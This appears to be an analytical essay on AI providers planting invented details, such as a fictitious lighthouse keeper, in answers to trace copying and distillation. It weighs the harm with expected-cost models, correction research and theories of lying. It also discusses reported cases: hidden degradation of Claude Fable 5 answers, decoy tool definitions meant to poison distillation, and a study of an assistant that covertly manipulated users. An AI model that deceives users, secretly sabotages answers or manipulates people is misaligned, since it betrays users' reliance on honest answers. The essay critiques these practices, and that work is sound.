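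According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might suggest the invented condition "bixonimania" to someone who only described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. The defence that nobody looks up an invented entry therefore fails here too, because users did not need to know the word to be given it. The team had chosen a mild condition, but a person with an eye infection could have blamed a computer screen and waited before seeing a doctor.

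In both cases the false claim spread without the warning on the original page. Someone copying the history from the assistant's answer into a leaflet could likewise leave out a note beside Amos Tredwick's name.

### Where a provider can recall a falsehood

A provider has the best chance of retracting a false marker while the answer is still in the user's conversation. It could correct the text there or write to the account holder. But neither correction would reach people who received the answer through another company's app, read it in a printout or heard the false claim from a friend.

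An invented name used as a marker makes republished copies of the answer easier to find than an ordinary error would. A web search for "Amos Tredwick" should return little except text derived from the assistant, whereas a search for a wrong year would return thousands of unrelated pages. A search for the name would still miss school essays, private emails and printed leaflets, and the provider could not force the owner of a website to change a page.

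Per-user markers would make the search much harder. If a million users were each given a different name for the keeper, the provider would have to search for all of them. Local historians could find several published accounts that contradict each other, with no way to tell which keeper was real.

AI answers can continue to cite a page after it is removed from the web. Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles after the eleventh day and questioned the services for four more days. Citations became less frequent, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on the last day, possibly from stored copies. The daily measurements ended there, so they do not show how long the citations lasted.

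Training data is harder to clean. A provider with a list of its invented names can filter them out of the training text for its next model, but it can't do this for a rival's model or for one that people have already downloaded. A single leaflet probably would not teach a model about Amos Tredwick, given how many documents the Heritage Pie experiment needed, but a popular story can appear on hundreds of pages. Crawlers also collect new pages quickly. GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler, made more than 29,000 requests to Yesilyurt's site in its first 12 hours.

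The spread of the name can also mislead a careful reader. Someone who doubts the assistant and searches the web may find the leaflet, then ask a second assistant that draws on the same leaflet. All three sources would name Amos Tredwick, so checking would make the reader more confident of something false.

### How well corrections work

A correction does not always undo the effect of a falsehood, even when it reaches the people who saw the falsehood. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the psychologists Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still relied on the paint and gas when they explained features of the fire. They did so less often if the correction also supplied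 another cause, such as arson.

This suggests that a provider should announce that Amos Tredwick never existed and also say who kept the lighthouse in the 1870s, so that readers have a true name to replace his. This is easy if the provider substituted Tredwick for a known keeper, but if it invented him to fill a gap in the records, it has no true name to offer.

Corrections work well on average. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most, but not all, of a falsehood's effect. Fears that corrections usually backfire also appear to be unfounded. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and found no correction that reliably strengthened the false belief. Most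 of those issues were political, and people are likely to defend their political beliefs more stubbornly than a minor planted falsehood.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which favours a provider that admits planting a marker. Corrections worked worse when people had considered the source credible, when they had met the falsehood several times, and when time had passed before the correction. A trusted assistant that tells everyone about the same invented keeper could easily meet all three conditions.

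The delay in correcting a false marker is particularly hard to avoid, because the marker is useful only while potential copiers believe it. A provider that published a correction about Amos Tredwick the next day would also be telling copiers which name to delete. It therefore has to leave its readers misinformed for as long as it wants to trace the answer, as Asinof did for forty years.

Getting people to see a correction is probably harder than getting them to accept it. If a million people read the marked history and half of them believe the name, 500,000 people need the correction. If 30% of them open it and 90% of those accept it, 365,000 people still believe in Amos Tredwick, not counting anyone who read the leaflet.

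### A simple model of expected harm

How much any of this matters depends on what people do with the false detail. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = marked answers × share of readers who believe the detail × share of believers who use it in a decision × average cost of each such decision

The table shows this calculation for two false details, assuming each answer has one reader. Every input is hypothetical, and the dollar figures are meant to include injury, lost time and financial loss.

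| Hypothetical input | Keeper's name | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who believe it | 50% | 50% |
| Share of believers who use it in a decision | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average cost per decision | $5 | $1,000 |
| **Expected harm** | **$250** | **$5,000,000** |

Fifty people use the false keeper's name, perhaps in a leaflet or a talk, and each spends a few minutes correcting it. But 5,000 people act on the false drug dose. If one in 50 of them needs hospital treatment costing $50,000, 100 people end up in hospital and the average cost is $1,000 per person. Planting a false dose in 50 answers would cause as much expected harm as planting a false keeper's name in a million.

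A provider could therefore greatly limit harm by keeping false markers away from medicine, law, money and safety, much as Liu and colleagues did. Some risk would remain, because the harm depends on what the reader wants the answer for, which the provider often does not know. If one of the million readers ordered a $2,000 bronze plaque in memory of Amos Tredwick, replacing it would cost eight times the estimate for all the readers together.

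The model also leaves out people who read the detail second-hand. Suppose that one marked answer in 1,000 ends up in a publication, and each publication has 2,000 readers. This adds two million readers to the original million. If the new readers believe and use the detail at the same rates, the expected harm triples, to $750 for the keeper and $15 million for the dose. A correction reduces the total only if it reaches people before they act on the detail.

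Those adjustments matter a great deal for a drug dose, but there the original estimate is already enough to rule out planting a false number. For the keeper, the adjusted cost is still well under a tenth of a cent per marked answer, which even a small benefit to the provider could outweigh. The model counts a false belief only if it affects a decision, so it cannot be used to judge whether misleading the other readers was wrong in itself.

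## Whether planting a false detail is a wrongful deception

Readers who never act on the name Amos Tredwick may still have a complaint against the provider that invented it. People usually mind when a friend lies to them, even when the lie is trivial and does them no harm. Whether these readers would be right to mind depends on whether the provider lied to them and, if so, whether its wish to trace copies justifies the lie.

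### Lying, misleading and deceiving

A statement can be a lie even if it fools nobody. *Legitimizing Lies* (Cox, 2022) gives the conditions that most philosophical definitions of lying share. A liar states something, believes that it is false or probably false, and takes the setting to be a "warranting context", meaning one in which the speaker presents the statement as true. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes warranting as an invitation to rely on what the speaker says. An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark issues no such invitation, so he is not lying. A pupil who invents a story about the dog eating the homework is lying, even if the teacher doesn't believe it.

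Deceiving, by contrast, requires success. The provider deceives a reader only if the reader ends up believing in Tredwick.

A speaker can also mislead without stating anything false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul gives the example of President Clinton's remark that "there is no improper relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The remark was defensible because it was in the present tense, but it encouraged listeners to believe there had never been such a relationship. A provider could similarly put up a web page naming Amos Tredwick as the keeper, then have its assistant write that one account gives the keeper's name as Amos Tredwick. That sentence would be true, but it would leave readers with the same false belief.

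Saul argues that this difference usually has no moral weight, because conversation works only if listeners can trust what speakers imply as well as what they assert. Bernard Williams made the related point that a listener with reason to be suspicious can doubt an assertion as easily as an implication. In the lighthouse case, the careful wording would make things slightly worse, because the provider would have to add a false page to the web.

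The plain version, in which the assistant simply names Tredwick, looks like a lie. Someone on the provider's staff chose the name and wrote down that it was false, which nobody does when a model makes up a keeper by accident. The provider therefore could not argue that nobody involved fits the definition of a liar on the grounds that a company has no single mind and the model may have no view about who kept the lighthouse. Cox avoids the difficulty of deciding what a company or model believes by asking only whether the company presents something false as true.

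Warning users that an assistant can make mistakes does not excuse planting a false detail, because users are still invited to rely on its answers. The warning prepares them for errors the provider failed to prevent, but not for errors the provider added deliberately. Similarly, a weather forecaster who expects sunshine and announces rain is lying, even after warning that forecasts can be wrong.

The provider might also say that it does not care whether readers believe in Tredwick, as long as copiers keep the name. This would have been a good defence under older definitions of lying, which required an intention to deceive, but recent philosophers have mostly dropped that requirement. In Cox's example, a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of a mob boss is still lying, even while hoping that nobody will believe the testimony. The provider's indifference also differs from what the philosopher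 Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is talk by people who do not care whether what they say is true. The provider does care, because the real keeper's name would not work as a false marker.

Some writers, following the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, have held that a false statement is a lie only if the listener is owed the truth, so a falsehood told to a thief would not be a lie. Cox rejects this definition because it uses the meaning of a word to settle a question that needs an argument. Even if the definition were right, it would clear the provider of lying only to copiers. A tourist who asks a question of a service that offers to answer questions does not seem to be in the same position as a thief.

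The provider is therefore lying. That does not settle whether it is doing wrong, because most people think that some lies are permissible.

### Misleading readers as a side effect

A provider could argue that it is trying to catch copiers, and that any readers it misleads are bystanders. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) discusses people in much the same position. A website advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise to teach people how to recognise false information online. A researcher put errors into Wikipedia to see how long they would take to be corrected. The people responsible must have foreseen that they might mislead somebody, but they did not want to and gained nothing if they did.

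Fallis calls this "side-effect disinformation" and counts it as genuine disinformation because it does not mislead people by accident. The teachers did not intend anyone to believe in a tropical Minnesota, but they did intend the website to be misleading, because nobody would have learned anything from an obvious fake. He concludes that disinformation is misleading information that has the function of misleading. It can acquire this function because its source designed it to mislead, or because the source regularly benefits when people believe it. Satire lacks this function because, although readers sometimes take a story in the Onion seriously, its editors neither intend this nor depend on it.

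The invented keeper Amos Tredwick has the function of misleading people, because copiers will delete him unless he looks real. Fallis also argues that a source that sees people being misled will often have a duty to correct them, and that an innocent falsehood can become disinformation if the source could correct it but doesn't. A provider that uses a false marker to trace its answers can't correct it while the marker is in use.

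None of this makes the practice wrong by definition. Fallis accepts that disinformation can be justified, and his examples include the Allies' deception about where the D-Day landings would take place. To judge whether a side effect is excusable, philosophers often turn to the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine permits someone to cause a harm that they foresee but do not intend, on four conditions:

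- the act is not wrong in itself
- the person aims only at the good effect
- the harm is not the means by which they achieve the good
- the good is important enough to justify the harm.

A standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life. The doctrine can permit this, but it does not permit giving the same dose in order to end the pain by killing the patient.

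Anyone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will say that a false marker fails the first condition. A defender of markers could reply that this assumes the answer. The third condition is therefore more informative, and it gives different results for the two main uses of a marker.

When a provider plants a false detail to catch a distiller, ordinary readers' false beliefs are a side effect rather than the means of catching the distiller. The invented Tredwick ends up in the rival's model whether or not any human reader believed in him. The provider may need to fool an engineer who cleans the rival's data, but that engineer is not a bystander.

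The doctrine of double effect does not excuse planting a false detail to trace what people retell, because the provider uses readers' false beliefs as the means. The tourist puts Tredwick in the leaflet because the tourist thinks he existed. If readers stopped believing in him, hardly anyone would repeat the name, and the provider would learn almost nothing.

This is awkward for the provider, because an invented fact is hardest to replace when the aim is to trace a retelling. The doctrine is more lenient when the aim is to catch distillers, but there the provider can instead watch accounts or pass on a harmless habit, such as ending answers with a question. Given these alternatives, it would struggle to meet the fourth condition, even though one invented keeper does little harm.

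A provider that follows the example of the Minnesota teachers could say that it intends the answer to be convincing but does not intend to convince anyone. A further objection is that this distinction may be too fine. It is easier to accept for a website that strangers may or may not find than for an assistant that gives a convincing falsehood directly to a person who has just asked for the facts.

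### The case for protective lies

The strongest defence of planting falsehoods comes from trade secret law. American law protects confidential information only if a company has taken reasonable precautions to keep it secret, and Cox shows that many ordinary precautions are deceptive. The producers of a television comedy labelled an audition script "USC Student Thesis Film" so that nobody would want to read it. Security teams set up decoy computers, called honeypots, to attract and study hackers. Companies put fictitious entries in client lists and databases. Cox argues that such measures satisfy the legal requirement, and that as deception becomes normal in computer security, a company that refuses to use it may one day not qualify for protection.

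The obvious objection is that the law should not reward lying because lying is wrong. Defenders of protective lies usually answer with the case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that even Immanuel Kant's strict theory can allow a lie here, because the murderer is already deceiving the householder by hiding the reason for asking. But Cox concedes that this argument does not excuse most deceptive precautions, which also reach people who have done nothing wrong. Her defence of these precautions must therefore hold even when innocent people may be deceived, which makes it especially relevant to AI answers.

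She says lies can do harm by giving people false beliefs that lead to bad decisions and by damaging trust. Not every lie has these effects. Few people, for instance, would be worse off for having a false belief about Miley Cyrus's favourite colour. She then describes five features that make a deception less likely to do harm: an entrapment structure, nonmateriality, misplaced trust, the lack of a reliance interest, and signalling. A deception does not need all five to be permissible, and one that has all five could still be wrong.

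She also argues only that enough deceptive precautions are permissible, or at least debatable, that ordinary morality cannot be used to show that the law is wrong to accept them. This is narrower than a general permission to lie. She largely sets aside the Kantian objection that a liar uses another person's reasoning as a tool, because the law is generally not that strict. A provider deciding how to treat its users cannot dismiss the objection for that reason, because the provider is not asking only what the law may accept.

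### The five features in a lighthouse answer

#### Entrapment structure

In Cox's main example, Yosef starts work on a secret project, and his manager tells him it is called "Canary". The manager gives each of Yosef's colleagues a different name, such as "Hummingbird" or "BlueJay". If "Canary" turns up in the press, the manager knows that Yosef leaked it. Yosef has a false belief about the project's name, but it cannot hurt him unless he breaks his duty to keep quiet. The deception has an entrapment structure because it can harm only a wrongdoer, and only through the wrongdoing.

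Google used a nonsense query to catch Bing copying its search results. It made the string "hiybbprqag" return an unrelated page, and Bing began to return the same page. Nobody looking for information would type "hiybbprqag", so Google misled none of its ordinary users. The test therefore involved even less deception than the case of Yosef, who had to believe something untrue.

The lighthouse answer lacks this structure. A tourist who puts the keeper's name in a leaflet has broken no duty, and may have asked for the history in order to write it. If a local historian then complains, the tourist is the one embarrassed. The answer also misleads people who never share it.

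#### Nonmateriality

Yosef makes no other decisions that depend on the codename. If his manager had lied about engineering specifications, the false belief could have caused real damage, and Cox thinks such a lie would probably be impermissible. The name of a Victorian lighthouse keeper matters about as little to most readers as a codename, which is the strongest point in the provider's favor.

It is still weaker than Yosef's case, because his manager knows what his job involves and the provider knows very little about why its users ask. A name that means nothing to most tourists could send someone researching the Tredwick family to the wrong county archive. Cox discusses the objection that liars overestimate how well they can predict harm, and answers that the harm from a mistake varies and that precautions might reduce it. Scale adds to the problem for an AI provider. If the false name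 affects a decision for one reader in 20,000, as in the earlier estimate, a manager who tries it on 40 employees will probably not affect any of their decisions, while a provider with a million readers should expect to affect 50.

#### Misplaced trust

Some trust is unwise, and a deception that reduces it may benefit people. Apple employees reportedly tell a story that the company sends plainclothes security agents to a bar near its offices to catch anyone who talks about work. True or not, the story makes employees more careful around strangers, and Cox sees little wrong with that. She also points out that the loss of trust can be limited. If Yosef learns about the codenames, he will probably distrust only his manager.

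Planted errors would not teach most readers to be careful with AI answers, because a false marker is meant to go unnoticed. Readers who did find out would have no reason to limit their distrust to answers about lighthouses, because only the provider knows which answers it has marked.

#### No reliance interest

Car engineers once attached fake parts to vehicles they were testing on public roads to mislead photographers working for competitors. The photographers were breaking no rule, and the deception affected exactly the decision they had to make, so the first two features cannot explain why the trick seems harmless. Cox argues that it seems harmless because people have little claim to rely on how a passing car looks. More generally, she weighs the value of the precaution against the value of being able to trust what people present in that setting. If trust matters more, she holds, the listener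 has a reliance interest.

A person who asks an assistant for the history of a lighthouse has a strong reliance interest, because the provider offers answers as a service and many users pay for them. Cox finds a strong reliance interest even in a less clear case. When a television studio circulates a fake script for a final episode, its employees may use it to decide whether to stay in their jobs, and deceiving them is probably wrong unless the studio reduces the risk.

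The provider also has a weaker justification than a company protecting a trade secret. Trade secret law protects information that society has some reason to let companies hide. The history of a lighthouse is public, and the provider wants to protect its investment in the model. That interest is legitimate, but it hardly entitles the provider to mislead a tourist about the 1870s.

#### Signalling

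A studio can avoid wrongly deceiving its employees by telling them that scripts for the final episode may be fake. Anyone who then relies on a script knows the risk. A fictitious entry can also contain its own warning, in details that a careful reader could recognize as a joke. The 1975 New Columbia Encyclopedia included an invented photographer, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, who was born in Bangs, Ohio, and died in an explosion while on assignment for Combustibles magazine.

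Amos Tredwick comes with no such clue. The provider could add one by writing that he was born in Humbug and drowned on a visit to the Sahara. Fewer readers would then believe he existed, but a distiller who checked the answers would also spot him sooner. A chatbot might also fail to recognize the clue, as several did with bixonimania, and repeat the name without it.

### Designs that would spare innocent readers

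Cox's framework suggests several ways to use invented details without misleading people who ask in good faith. In the one closest to her own example, a company's assistant could give employees different codenames for a confidential project. The employees would have agreed to keep their codename to themselves, and any of the codenames would work equally well in meetings between people who had received the same one. This would be impractical if colleagues with different codenames had to work together, which is why Yosef's colleagues work separately in Cox's example.

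A provider could also copy Google's method and prepare a false answer to a question that no honest user would ask, perhaps about a lighthouse whose name is a meaningless string of letters. This would restore the entrapment structure almost completely. But a distiller would have to ask the question to collect the answer, and it has no more reason to ask than anyone else.

A provider could also give false details only to accounts it has already linked to distillation. The people behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described had lied to get access, so Korsgaard's argument about lying to liars applies to them fairly well. But if the provider is certain about an account, it can close it instead, and if it is not certain, it will sometimes lie to innocent people. In a service with 100 million honest users, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them would expose 100,000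 people to false answers.

Fiction avoids the problem in a different way. If a parent asks for a bedtime story about a lighthouse, the assistant can name the keeper Amos Tredwick without lying, because no one is expected to rely on a story's details. The provider could put distinctive names in any number of stories and look for them elsewhere. But it would learn only where its stories spread, and histories may spread quite differently.

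All these designs work by excluding anyone who asks a factual question because they want to know the answer. When a provider gives such a person a false detail, the only point left in its favour is that the detail is trivial.

### Reliable channels of communication

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view would restrict the provider even more. In *Speech Matters* (2014), she defends what Cox describes as a qualified moral absolutism about lying. Shiffrin treats lying and deceiving as separate wrongs, so a lie can be wrong even if nobody believes it. People cannot look into each other's minds, so they depend on sincere speech to learn what others think. A liar presents an insincere statement as sincere, which makes this channel of communication less reliable.

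On this view, it doesn't matter that a false belief about a lighthouse keeper does little harm. Cox also borrows Shiffrin's term "channels", but she decides case by case whether a channel deserves protection. Shiffrin starts with a presumption that speakers are truthful and asks what could suspend it.

In what Shiffrin calls a suspended context, listeners have no right to assume that a speaker is being truthful, and the reasons for this are open to them. Stage plays and games of bluff are clear cases. A provider that wanted its answers to count as a suspended context would have to tell users when to stop assuming that the assistant is truthful. If it told them not to trust any answer about history, they would have little reason to ask about history. If it said only that a few unspecified answers contained invented details, users, unlike a theatre audience, would not know when to stop assuming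 truthfulness.

Shiffrin's theory does not fit AI perfectly. It concerns access to what a speaker thinks, and an assistant probably thinks nothing about lighthouse keepers. Users are not trying to find out what the provider's staff believe either. But they do rely, in a comparable way, on the answer coming from an attempt to answer their question. An accidental error reflects how good the system is and becomes less common as the system improves, whereas a planted detail like Tredwick would remain however good the model became.

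Korsgaard's reading of Kant leads to a similar objection. She argues that nobody can agree to a lie as the liar presents it. If a borrower promises to repay money but doesn't intend to, a lender who believes the promise has not agreed to what is really happening, and a lender who sees through it is knowingly making a gift. A reader who knew that the provider had made up the name Tredwick might still accept the answer, but would be accepting a history without the keeper's name, which is not what the provider offered.

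These objections go further than Cox's framework, but her framework is enough to reject a false marker in an ordinary factual answer, mainly because the reader has a strong reliance interest and no warning. Shiffrin's view makes a practical difference when a detail is so trivial that nobody could plausibly act on it. Someone who cares only about harm and trust might allow that lie if it stayed secret. I would not put much weight on this exception, because a provider knows little about what its readers will do.

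### Rules for the model and rules for its maker

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that the model should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It rules out white lies and false impressions created with true statements, but exempts role-play and other speech that both sides understand is not sincere.

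Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In the lighthouse case, a model that invented Tredwick on its own initiative and presented him as real would fall short of either standard.

It is less clear what happens when the company wants the falsehood. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described everything after its overview as "direct instructions to the model". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, below OpenAI's own instructions in the chain of command. Such a rule limits what the model may do by default but gives users little protection against the company that wrote it.

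A provider could plant the name without making its model break an honesty rule. The model could write the real keeper's name, and other software could replace it before the user saw the answer. Or the provider could train the model on invented documents about Tredwick, as researchers did with Heritage Pie, so that the model repeated his name like any other fact. The provider would be asking the model to lie only if it told the model to present a known invention as true. In all three cases, the reader would receive the same false sentence from the same company.

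Anthropic's decoy tools are another example of this gap. The company put those falsehoods in the model's instructions, so a rule about what Claude tells people does not cover them.

There are still good reasons to hold a company to the standard it sets for its model. Users care whether the answer is honest, and have no reason to care which part of the system produced it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Spec a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. If OpenAI published that description and then secretly added falsehoods to its models' answers, it would also mislead people about its standards. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec tells the model not to get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so a company that had other software insert the lie would be doing what it forbids its model to do.

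In an earlier version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promised to be transparent with users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, and about any significant ways it adapted that behaviour, for example through system messages. These promises are among the document's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz says the October revision left unchanged. Secretly planting names in thousands of answers would be hard to reconcile with these promises. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that a brief test on one lighthouse was not significant.

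The Spec does not guarantee that every answer is true. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". That admission covers models that fall short of the standard despite OpenAI's efforts, but it does not warn of falsehoods that OpenAI inserts deliberately.

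## What happened to trust when hidden changes were discovered

People who learn that an assistant's answers contain planted falsehoods have reason to doubt the other details too. The provider can't reassure them by publishing a list of the planted falsehoods, because anyone copying the answers could read it too.

Nobody has measured how users would react to such a discovery. The nearest evidence comes from two things Anthropic hid from users in 2026 and from experiments in which people discovered that an AI had been wrong or had misled them.

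### One planted detail in a thousand

Suppose a provider admits that one in every 1,000 details in its answers is an invented marker, but does not say which ones. A history of a lighthouse with 20 details would then have about a 2% chance of containing at least one marker. The reader could check all 20 details or accept the risk.

If each check takes two minutes, someone who checks everything spends about 33 hours for every planted detail they find. Checking is worth the trouble only when a mistake would be expensive:

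check if (chance that the detail is false) × (loss from relying on it) > (cost of checking)

If a check costs $1 of the reader's time, it is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $1,000. A tourist would sensibly accept the risk, but a reader who wants to order a $2,000 plaque in memory of Amos Tredwick should check the name first. So should anyone about to spend $2,000 based on any other detail, and 999 times in 1,000 that detail will not be a marker.

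AI answers already contain accidental errors, and the fewer they contain, the more a provider has to lose by planting false markers. If 20 details in 1,000 are wrong by accident, one planted detail makes 21, and a reader who was content not to check before has little reason to start. But if only one detail in 10,000 is wrong by accident, planting one marker per 1,000 makes false details 11 times as common.

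An error count also leaves out how readers cope with errors. Frequent users of an assistant learn where it tends to slip, such as on obscure dates or long calculations, and check those answers. That doesn't help them catch markers, which could be anywhere and which the provider has chosen to look right. Readers must also rely on the provider to say how rare markers are, when it has just admitted to planting falsehoods. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 100, their estimate of the average rate rises from 1 to 1.9 per 1,000.

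### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. In a passage Willison quoted on his blog, the company wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models or designing AI chips. The model would still answer, and users would see no notice. Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

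Some coverage misidentified what the hidden safeguard targeted. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that it weakened answers to suspected distillation, but Anthropic had contrasted the hidden limits with its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which were visible to users. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still lists distillation and frontier AI development as separate triggers. Anthropic said it worried about frontier development because Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

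Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked about a model that turns "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease asks about the AI part of their work.

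Howard's complaint would apply just as well if every user saw a notice, so not all of the criticism was about secrecy. Lambert separated the restrictions from their secrecy in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He thought the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity could be frustrating but that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and he saw the hidden one as the damaging part.

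Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. It would now visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and give a reason to developers whose software connects to Claude directly. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it to learn what triggers it. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restriction itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also defended it on national security grounds.

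In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepted that narrow, hidden limits would directly affect the fewest users. He still thought they did more harm, because unaffected users would suspect that they had been affected. Anthropic had secretly weakened its answers to 0.03% of queries. If users worried about this in 3% of queries, a hypothetical figure, they would suspect 100 times as many queries as were actually weakened. He did see many people confidently claiming that the true rate must be much higher than 0.03%. He argued that a visible switch to Opus in 0.3% of cases, ten times the hidden rate, would be far less disruptive.

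Anthropic's average was little comfort to the people most likely to be affected. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, Anthropic would have weakened 3% of their requests. If they sent 0.1% of the traffic, the figure would be 30%. An engineer at one of these organisations who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed on its own or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

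Anthropic intended the hidden limits to make certain help worse, not to trace it as a marker would, and it did not announce that it would put false statements in answers. A weakened answer could waste days of an engineer's work, and some of the anger was about that loss, which an invented lighthouse keeper would not cause. In other ways, Fable's users were better off than readers of a false marker would be. Anthropic had published the policy, however obscurely, and named the subjects it covered, so someone asking about lighthouses had no reason to worry. Anthropic could also end the practice by changing how it handled new requests, whereas a provider that stopped planting Amos Tredwick would leave him in every leaflet that already named him.

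Even with visible limits, users could not always tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent testers searched logs to find out, because Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. These switches could greatly affect test scores. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

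### The decoy tools in Claude Code

The leak that revealed the decoy tools came from a file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which Anthropic released on 30 March 2026, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that about 500,000 lines of code were leaked, and quoted the company blaming human error.

Kim, the developer who blogs as alex000kim, worked out how the program requests decoys. The copy on the user's computer adds a "fake_tools" option to its messages, which asks Anthropic's server to insert decoy tool definitions into the model's instructions. It does this only if four conditions hold:

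- Anthropic built the feature into that release
- the user is running the command-line version
- the user connects directly to Anthropic, not through another company
- a remote switch is on.

If a rival trained a model on recordings of this traffic, the model might try to use tools that do not exist.

The code that creates the decoys runs on Anthropic's server and did not leak, so the leaked code does not show what the decoys looked like, how often the server added them, or whether it ever did. The Hacker News (2026) reported as fact that the system injects fake tools, but the leak does not confirm this.

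The effect on users is just as unclear. If the model had tried to use a decoy, Claude Code would have returned an error because it had no such tool, and the user might have lost some time. Anthropic could have prevented this by telling the model to ignore the decoys, but that instruction would also have been on the server.

Kim thought that anyone serious about distillation could find a way around the decoys after about an hour with the source code. One way is to delete the "fake_tools" option from each message before it reaches Anthropic. The decoys therefore depended on secrecy, and discovery both removed most of their value and exposed Anthropic to criticism. The leaked code also contained a measure that involved no falsehood, which Anthropic had limited to its own staff. The server replaced some of the model's text with a summary, so anyone recording the traffic would get less of the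 original.

The decoys seem to have upset people less than other parts of the leak did. In the online discussion that Kim followed, the most popular topic was a feature that detected users swearing at the program. Scientific American reported concern about code that hid Claude Code's role in writing public software. People may mind a trick aimed at copiers less than one aimed at themselves, as Cox's idea of an entrapment structure would suggest, but reactions to one leak are weak evidence. The decoys also affected users less directly than a false marker in an answer would, since no user had asked for a list of tools and relied on the reply.

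Users who doubted Anthropic could point to other cases besides these two. Goldman mentions earlier complaints that the company had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it worse, and Malwarebytes reported that Anthropic removed a hidden date marker from the program after people found it.

### Experiments on trust after discovery

Public anger does not show how much ordinary users' trust changed. Usage figures for Fable 5 would not settle the question either, because Anthropic later withdrew the model for unrelated reasons. Experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect, although none used a planted marker.

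The closest study is by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people in the United States ask an AI assistant for advice on a topic such as managing money. The assistant secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, 238 people saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by labels on the replies that used manipulative tactics. The other 250 saw no warnings. Everyone then rated the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7. In the table, Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

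| Rating | No warnings | Warnings | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The warnings lowered people's opinion of the assistant's motives more than their opinion of its ability. A provider caught planting names could expect a similar reaction, because a planted name shows the provider's willingness to mislead people rather than its model's ignorance of history.

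Smith and colleagues then told all the participants about the hidden aim. Most of those who had seen no warnings had not known about it. In that group, the average rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and the average intention to act on it fell from 4.24 to 3.63, even though they had received no new advice and had only learned the motive behind it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing how users would respond if a provider confessed.

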